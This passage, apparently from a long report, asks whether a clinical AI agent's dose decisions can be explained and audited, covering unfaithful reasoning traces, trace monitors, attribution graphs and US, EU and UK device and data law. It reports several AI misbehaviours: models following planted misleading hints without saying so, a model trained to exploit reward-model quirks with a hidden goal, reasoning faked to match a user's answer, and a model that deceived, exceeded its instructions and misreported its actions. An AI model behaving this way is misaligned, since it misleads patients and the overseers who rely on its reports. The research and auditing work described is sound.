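The assertion misled the models more often, and their responses mentioned it less. The traces were much more informative than the responses. In the two open models, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the misleading sentence, far above the rates in Anthropic's study, probably in part because a sentence placed right after the answer options is hard to miss. Errors in real charts are rarely as easy to spot.

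Among responses that didn't mention the sentence, between 61% and 88% had adopted the wrong answer after a bare assertion, but only 2% to 15% had after fabricated evidence. So an investigator who finds no mention of a suspicious note in the agent's response can't conclude that the note had no effect.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for decisions steered by something other than the clinical evidence. They set it to raise false alarms on 5% of clean answers. It caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% when it read responses, whichever model wrote them. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the monitor's guidance after studying the same data. Without the guidance, it caught 46%.

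The leading AI companies withhold the full traces of their models. A manufacturer that builds its agent on a rented model may therefore be able to log only the response, which is less informative than the trace. It could instead use an open model or negotiate access to the traces, and this choice matters a good deal to anyone who later investigates a harm.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

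Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine what it computes instead of relying on its own explanation. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to contribute to many unrelated tasks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore substitutes 30 million "features" for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph showing which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the next word.

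One test of this method used a short medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain below her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances".

This question is sensible because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. The prompt never names the condition, but the graph contained features for it. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features in turn promoted features for other symptoms of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. A competing group of features represented gallbladder and bile duct disease.

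A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself while it processed the same prompt. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms faded, and the model's most likely question changed to one about reduced appetite, a common sign of bile duct and gallbladder disease. This is much better evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers removed a supposed step in the reasoning and got the change that the graph had predicted. In this case, the reason the model wrote after its answer also matched the graph.

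Another of their cases is closer to that of the patient on the diuretic. A 45-year-old man had been tired and short of breath for a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain, then gave a fluent rationale about heart attacks, angina and heart failure. In the graph, the ankle swelling and breathlessness fed into heart-failure features, as they should. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced the answer.

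The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Even in these cases, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. It includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for activity that the substitute fails to reproduce. In some other experiments, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

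The method also takes the model's attention as given. Attention is the process by which a model draws information from earlier words in its input, and the graphs don't explain why it drew on some words more than others. For the Tuesday dose, they don't explain why the ankles counted for so much and the blood pressure for so little, which is a large part of what the investigator wants to know.

Attribution graphs are also hard to use on an agent. Each graph explains one word, given all the text before it. If the agent wrote 400 words of reasoning before "increase", a graph for "increase" might show only that it followed from the previous sentence. Somebody would also have to build a substitute for the exact model in the product, which requires access to the model's internals. A manufacturer that rents its model doesn't have that access.

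*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, maps roughly where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, most medical processing happens in the first half of the layers. Researchers could use such a map to decide where to look, but it can't explain why a system chose a particular dose.

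A newer technique that Linzmayer and Elhadad brought to medicine may be more useful to an investigator, because it needs no access to the model's internals. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had adopted the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning in that first part. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the misleading sentence had offered fabricated evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. Some of that delay may be normal, since models often settle on an answer late.

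Someone investigating the Tuesday dose could use the same method to find the sentence in the trace after which "increase" became likely. If that sentence came before the first mention of the patient's weight, the weight probably didn't determine the decision. The method requires the full trace and a model that can continue from a partial one.

### What the agent was trying to do

Even if the investigator established that the ankle swelling and weight gain had produced the dose change, they still wouldn't know the agent's intent, meaning the goal or consideration behind its action. The agent may have been treating the fluid retention, or agreeing with a patient who had asked for stronger tablets. It may have changed the dose quickly because its developer had trained it to score well for resolving cases without calling a nurse. Or it may have followed an instruction in a retrieved document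 to favour higher doses. In all these cases, the order to the pharmacy would be the same, and the log would contain the same sound clinical reason.

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards to match a user's answer. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the graph indicated that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit. Similarly, if a patient wrote that her last doctor would have doubled the dose, a clinical agent might assess her symptoms in whatever way led to the doubled dose of 80 mg.

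Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately given a hidden goal. Many developers train models using a reward model, an automatic scorer that rates the models' answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit the scorer's supposed quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. One supposed quirk was that the scorer would rate poems more highly if they ended with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these quirks that was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the subject. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance of the model writing such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

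They also asked this model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and it answered "chocolate", another of the scorer's supposed preferences. Most of the push towards "chocolate" came from what looked like a habit of mentioning it in recipes, and only a little came from the features about the scorer. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". The answer seems to have come from both habit and an attempt to please the scorer. If an agent's dose change had a similar mixture of causes, it might have no single intent for an investigator to find.

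Lindsey et al. knew which goal to look for because their colleagues had put it in the model. An investigator would have to search a commercial agent for a goal that nobody had described and that might not exist.

A hidden instruction is easier to find, since a complete log would contain all the text the agent read. The instruction need not be malicious. Doctors and nurses copy old notes forward, so an outdated plan can look like a current order. Models also seem to be strongly influenced by who appears to be speaking. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, a bare assertion of the wrong answer raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that answer by 71 points when the assertion appeared to come from an authority, and by 4 points when it appeared to come from the patient.

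Newer and more capable models can also have these problems. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to report its actions accurately.

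OpenAI's tests caught these faults before release, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In a clinic, an agent that exceeds its instructions might change a drug the cardiologist had told it to leave alone. If an agent can misreport its own actions, its summary isn't reliable evidence of what it did, let alone why, so the software around the model has to log the agent's actions.

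### What an investigator could say about the Tuesday dose

Suppose that the log is complete and the manufacturer can still run the exact model. The investigator notices an old entry in the chart, written by a nurse six months earlier, that reads "consider doubling furosemide". The agent's written reasoning doesn't mention it. They run the saved prompt 1,000 times as it stood, then 1,000 times for each of several altered versions, with these invented results:

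| Version of the prompt | Runs that gave "increase" |
|---|---|
| As logged | 600 |
| Blood pressure changed from 98/60 to 128/80 | 610 |
| Ankle swelling and weight gain both deleted | 480 |
| Nurse's old note deleted | 150 |

The blood pressure made a difference of one percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The investigator can report that the low reading had little or no effect on the model's decision. A cardiologist can then say whether it should have mattered. With only 100 runs of each version, the margin would have been about 14 points and the finding much weaker.

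The note had a large effect on the agent's decision. Without it, only 150 runs in 1,000 gave "increase", so at most 150 of the 600 original runs that gave "increase" would have done so without the note. The chance that Tuesday's dose change depended on the note is therefore at least 450 in 600, or 75%, provided the reruns match Tuesday's conditions. That would meet the standard civil courts generally use, which is whether something is more likely than not. The investigator can also say that the agent's written reasoning left out the most important known influence on its decision.

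The investigators couldn't say why the nurse's note outweighed the blood pressure. The agent may have treated the note as medical evidence or as an order, or its training may have rewarded it for following staff. Rerunning the test with the note reworded as a remark from the patient would narrow the possibilities but wouldn't reveal the agent's goal. The investigators also couldn't be sure they had found every influence, because a rerun tests only what somebody thinks to change. If they had overlooked the note, they would have correctly reported that the agent ignored a low blood pressure, but they would have missed the main cause.

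## Does the law require individual decisions to be explainable?

Device regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wouldn't keep the agent off the market solely because nobody could say why the nurse's old note outweighed the low blood pressure. They judge a product mainly by its benefits and risks across the patients it is for. Explanations can still determine whether software needs FDA review at all in the US, and a patient in Europe may be able to demand one after an automated decision.

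### What the FDA has to find

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on devices, the FDA judges safety and effectiveness across groups of patients. A device counts as effective, for instance, if it gives clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population". Suppose that in a large trial, heart-failure patients treated by the agent were hospitalised less often than patients under usual care and had no more faints or kidney injuries. The manufacturer could meet the standard with that result without explaining any individual dose.

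The 510(k) route has a different test, which doesn't require explanations either. The new device must have the same intended use as an older one. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If a company replaced a fixed dosing formula with a language model, a reviewer could decide that the model's opacity raises a different question of safety or effectiveness, and the company would then have to take the De Novo route or seek premarket approval.

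The FDA can also require more than the statute does. When it creates a category of moderate-risk device, it can attach "special controls", conditions that every product in the category must meet. These could include a log of every action or some form of explanation.

### Advice that a clinician can check

Congress did make explanation count in one part of the statute. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it took some clinical decision support software out of the definition of a device, which leaves the FDA no device review to carry out. The software has to meet all four of the criteria that the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document:

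- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

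In the FDA's examples, heart-failure software that gives a doctor the available treatments for a patient's stage of disease, following guidelines, can be exempt from regulation as a device. Software that predicts a heart-failure patient's hospital admission from daily heart rate and blood pressure is a device, because the FDA regards its output as specific and time-critical. The agent that raised the diuretic dose would be a device however well it explained its decisions, because it deals with a patient instead of a professional and because it acts instead of recommending.

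Explanation matters more for an advisory version that only suggests to the cardiologist that the dose might be too low. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language its inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. Most of these recommendations concern the product in general rather than individual decisions. The FDA includes "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a manufacturer might summarise, so software isn't ruled out just because it uses a learned model.

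The guidance gives two examples of software that fails only the fourth criterion. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or how independent the validation data were, and doctors can't see which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other uses a database of clinical studies to rank treatments for depression, but doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or supply the full reports.

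Because both products are opaque, the FDA regulates them. Their manufacturers can still apply for authorisation under the ordinary tests of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence, and might pass without making the software any easier to understand.

The exemption therefore rewards manufacturers for adding explanations, whether or not they are faithful. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to check the fourth criterion. Such testing can show that doctors understand an explanation, but not that the variables it names produced the advice. Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a concept that a language model cites usually leaves its answer unchanged.

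A cardiologist could still review such advice properly by checking it against the chart and the guideline. The word "basis" in the statute could mean only these, but the FDA's complaint about undisclosed variables in the mammogram example suggests that the agency wants something closer to the real causes of the advice.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published its new guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it with minor corrections on January 29. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could previously offer only a list of recommendations. The FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital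 stays and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA still considers such software a device because it fails the third criterion, but allows it to be sold without authorisation. Software that advises on diuretics would often not qualify for this concession, because cardiologists might disagree about what to do. For a patient with swollen ankles and a blood pressure of 98/60, one might raise the dose, another might leave it unchanged and a third might want to see her first.

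The FDA also moved its exclusion of time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It is also concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. In one pair of examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events qualifies for enforcement discretion, but the same software predicting events in the next 24 hours does not.

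The boundary between those two is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, and that its overall approach to CDS software is unchanged. Covington also notes that the guidance doesn't address AI or software for patients. The FDA does state that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, but leaves its regulation to other policies.

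### What FDA officials have said about black boxes

FDA officials have discussed opaque models more freely than the agency has in its guidance, and they haven't all agreed. McCaughan (2024), in *AI And The ‘Black Box’ Problem*, reported that the agency was more comfortable with such models than some might think. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports that officials from the FDA's centres for drugs and for biologics had said unexplainable models could be acceptable, although transparency is important. Hilary Marston, the chief medical officer, said a black box could be a problem because reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application.

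These officials were talking about AI used in applications to the agency, such as a model that a drug company might use to analyse its trial data. Marston's concern is serious there, because a reviewer who cannot repeat the analysis cannot check the evidence. It applies only partly to an agent that treats patients. The reviewer could recalculate the results of the agent's trial from the patients' outcomes without knowing why the model chose any of the doses. Because Marston's concern is about repeating a result, a company could also partly address it by giving the FDA access to a fixed version of the model.

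### The end of labels for AI in health records

Until now, separate federal duties have covered AI inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies the software for these records. According to HHS (2023), more than 96% of US hospitals rely on certified products to provide care.

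Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. They include who built the tool and who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The list is often called a model card or nutrition label. It describes the tool as a whole, so a doctor could learn from it how often the sepsis alert was right, but not why it went off for a particular patient.

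The government has now decided to drop this duty. ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the model cards. It also drops a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditor.

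ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most commenters on the proposal opposed the change. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. Michael Craige, who runs a company named Precoh, made the same case in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*. He argued that without a standard label, each hospital has to investigate every algorithm itself. ONC's point about clinicians doesn't rebut this argument, because a purchasing committee would read the card before the tool went live.

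Nonalgorithmic also slightly overstates the case when it argues that the rule against discrimination is now the only minimum federal requirement for AI tools outside the FDA's device review. Decision support software escapes that review only if a clinician can examine the basis of its advice, and the information the FDA recommends providing for this purpose overlaps heavily with the 31 attributes. But the FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and the agency doesn't have to check exempt software before it goes on sale. A hospital that wants the information can require it by contract.

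### Logs, transparency and oversight in the EU

European device law resembles American law on this point. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must show that the benefits of its product outweigh the risks and design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance". For a model that gave different answers on identical charts, the repeatability requirement might be a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity.

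The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, falls into this class if a notified body has to check the product. That would include almost any agent that changes doses. Four articles of the Act bear most directly on an audit:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | What it would mean for the Tuesday dose |
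|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Manufacturer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | A log of the agent's operation would exist |
| 13 | Manufacturer | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and supply instructions on its accuracy and limits | The hospital would know how the agent performs and when not to trust it |
| 14 | Manufacturer | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it | The cardiologist could reverse the dose or switch the agent off |
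| 26 | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | A named person would be responsible for watching the agent |

The logging duties are fairly loose. Article 12 requires enough recording to help identify risks and monitor the system, but it prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A manufacturer might therefore log the order sent to the pharmacy but not the full prompt, which would be needed to rerun the decision. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A hospital that kept them for only six months could delete them long before a patient's three-year deadline to sue.

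Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation, because users must be able to interpret the system's output. On a strict reading, a cardiologist can't interpret "increase furosemide to 80 mg daily" without knowing what led to it. On a looser reading, she needs to know only what the output means, how reliable it is and for which patients. No court has settled the question, but the text favours the looser reading. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", which implies that some high-risk systems will have no such ability.

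Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action either. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. An agent that changed doses within limits set by a doctor could probably comply if someone was able to watch and stop it, though that person might not notice a bad dose.

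### Why the right to an explanation mostly misses medical devices

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a hospital, bank or other user bases on a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient who fainted after a dose change, for example, might consider that the change harmed their health.

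But the right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which sorts AI by use, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, which lists the EU's product safety laws, including the device regulations. An agent that manages diuretics falls under Annex I and isn't listed in Annex III, so Article 86 appears not to apply to it.

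Some health uses are in both. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The hospital would have to explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision, but it wouldn't have to trace the computation inside the model. For example, it might tell a patient that the software had ranked her as non-urgent based on her pulse, age and symptoms, and that a nurse had accepted the ranking.

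### Later dates and a possible way out

None of the four articles in the table applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices. The Annex I date is a year later than the Act originally provided.

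The duties might never apply to devices directly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the medical device regulations that would also move those regulations to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission would have to take the requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. The reform would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopted it. The duty to build in logging would then depend on those detailed rules, and so would the presumption in liability law that a product without a legally required log is defective.

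Supporters of such a move can point out that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws, and that notified bodies already examine device software. The objection is that the device regulations contain no equivalent of Article 12 for individual actions, so simplifying the paperwork could deprive investigators of a guaranteed record.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

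A European patient may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes without human involvement and that significantly affect a person. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also provide safeguards, which, if it relies on consent, include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

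The Tuesday dose change could well qualify, since nobody approved it and it affected the patient's health. If the cardiologist had approved it first, the hospital would argue that a person made the decision, but that argument might fail if the approval were a formality. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision when the lender drew strongly on it.

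The same court considered what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. It said a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that the company could tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

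An investigator could give a patient on the diuretic that kind of account by rerunning the saved prompt. With the invented results above, the hospital could tell her that the nurse's old note had made a large difference and her blood pressure almost none. It is uncertain whether this would be enough. The court suggested describing how the result depends on the data, but "principles actually applied" seems to mean a faithful explanation, which nobody may be able to give for a language model. The judges didn't have to choose between the two because a credit score usually comes from a fixed formula that its maker can read.

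A breach of the GDPR can lead to a fine, compensation or an order to stop processing data, but it doesn't affect whether a notified body certifies the device. A manufacturer could therefore hold a valid CE mark for an agent that a hospital could not lawfully use without a doctor's involvement or the patient's consent.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works mainly under regulations from 2002, which require safety and performance but not an explanation of each output. The MHRA has instead promoted explanation through principles. In 2021, it agreed ten guiding principles for machine learning in devices with the FDA and Health Canada. One covers the performance of the "human-AI team" and whether people can interpret the model's outputs.

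In 2024 the three regulators added principles on transparency, which they defined as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, meaning how it reached a result. They thereby acknowledged that the logic of some devices won't be available. Neither set of principles is binding.

The MHRA is also reconsidering its rules. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework during 2026. The commission can only advise, so the government would have to change the regulations to make an explanation of each decision a legal condition of sale.

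British data protection law gives patients some rights over individual decisions. Parliament loosened the general limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tighter ones for decisions that use health data. When no person was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the organisation must give the patient information about it, let her contest it and have a person intervene if she asks.

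### What manufacturers disclose in practice

No regulator insists on explanations, but manufacturers could still offer them voluntarily. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the public summaries that accompany FDA decisions on AI devices. They downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and used software to search for words such as "explainability", "traceability" and "bias". Seven researchers then judged whether each mention was real evidence or a passing remark. They also checked summaries that contained none of the keywords.

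The researchers scored the summaries against FUTURE-AI, an international guideline with six principles. A device scored for explainability if its summary described something like a heat map or a highlighted region of a scan. It scored for traceability if there was a means of auditing it, such as logging or a record of which data and model version the manufacturer used. The researchers excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and reported percentages for the other 519. The last column below gives the percentages for all 1,105.

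| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (e.g. stress tests, repeatability) | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality (e.g. testing at several sites) | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

None of the 519 summaries covered all six principles, and 128 had no evidence for any of them. Adding back the excluded summaries brings the number with no evidence to 714 of 1,105, or about 65%. The share of summaries reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share reporting on explainability never exceeded 5.5%, and no summary reported on it in 2023.

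The summaries that did score contained little that would help an investigator. Evidence of explainability was mostly heat maps and highlighted regions, which have the weaknesses of any method that scores inputs. Evidence of traceability was mostly references to technical files, version control and testing procedures. These can help establish which model was running on a given day, but not its inputs or outputs.

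Salih and colleagues had only the public summaries, but manufacturers give the FDA much more information in confidence. Some devices whose summaries show no evidence of traceability may keep excellent logs. The yes-or-no scoring also treats a single heat map and a careful study of explanations as equal. The figures therefore reflect what outsiders can find out more than what the FDA knows. For more than nine in ten of the 519 devices, a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer how an output could be traced.

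## Is proven performance enough without an explanation?

Regulators authorise opaque devices on evidence of how well they perform. Some doctors and philosophers agree that performance should take priority over explanation. Others think nobody should use an opaque model for a serious decision if one that people can understand would be adequate. Both sides developed their arguments mainly for software that reads scans or predicts risks, so the arguments need some adjustment to apply to an agent that changes a patient's diuretic.

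### The case for performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder since the mid-20th century, and nobody is sure how it works. Patients benefited because doctors relied on results without waiting for a theory. If medicine accepts such drugs, the argument goes, it can accept an opaque model that demonstrably works. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) attributes this view to a 2021 article by McCoy and colleagues, and rejects it.

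Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect smokers from lung cancer, but a large American trial of beta-carotene with vitamin A stopped early in 1996 because the people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying more often. So even if an AI agent faithfully explained why it raised a dose, its reasoning could rest on a mistaken theory of the body.

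Insisting on explanations may also lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque model makes 20 dangerous dosing errors in every 10,000 decisions and a readable one makes 30. Anyone who prefers the readable model has to say what benefit to patients justifies the ten extra errors.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call current explanation methods a "false hope". In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, doctors usually can't tell whether the explanation of an individual output is sensible, and fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights the lower left lung, a doctor may assume that the model detected the same shadow a radiologist would see there. However, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks, Ghassemi finds explanations useful for auditing a system and catching its biases.

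Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the philosophical version of the case. They call it computational reliabilism: people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, whether or not anyone can follow that process. More formally,

P(next results are right | reliable system) > P(next results are right | earlier successes were luck)

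For example, staff using an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses may believe that a dose is right because the system usually gets doses right. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software against known solutions and real data, from testing whether its results survive small changes in the assumptions, from its record in use, and from expert judgment. Requiring only that a reliable system do better than a lucky one is a weak standard, and it doesn't settle how reliable a dosing system must be.

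Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools only replace one problem of trust with another. A heat map comes from another piece of software, so a doctor needs a reason to believe that it represents the model, and then a reason to believe that reason. This is a fair objection to untested explanations, but researchers can test some explanations, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the preeclampsia features inside Claude.

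Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism holds that a reliable result justifies a belief but not an action. If a system correctly predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, one doctor may start antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can accept the prediction, but whether to treat at once depends on values as well as facts. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a doctor to deliberate before anyone acts. The agent changed the dose on Tuesday without this deliberation, so their argument, the best-known philosophical defence of opaque medical AI, doesn't cover the change.

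Some critics thought even this defence went too far. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues found some of the arguments compelling but still saw "reasons for fear".

### The case for understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. She recommends building models that people can read in the first place.

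Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted reoffending about as well. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke predictor that matched the most accurate methods and was as easy to read as a doctor's scoring sheet.

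Readable models also make it easier for clinicians to account for information the software lacks. A cardiologist may have heard that a patient has hardly eaten since her husband died. With a readable formula, the cardiologist can see whether it already includes poor appetite and adjust the dose if it doesn't.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only make companies report how well readable methods do on the same task. Neither rule would force a regulator to accept worse results for patients, so both are hard to oppose on performance grounds. But they help only where a readable model can do the task. A formula might choose a diuretic dose from weight, blood pressure and kidney tests, but no readable model can talk with a patient about her breathlessness.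 Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model, but she was writing before language models could hold such conversations.

### The model that thought asthma was protective

The best-known example of why performance may not be enough comes from an American project in the 1990s. It used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

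Asthmatics with pneumonia did have a below-average death rate in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a model had classed them as low-risk and hospitals had sent them home as a result, they would have lost the treatment that was saving them.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't know what else needed fixing. The networks might, for example, have learned that pregnancy was protective too, if pregnant women also got faster care. The project chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, although it was much less accurate on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86 for the networks. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than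 one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

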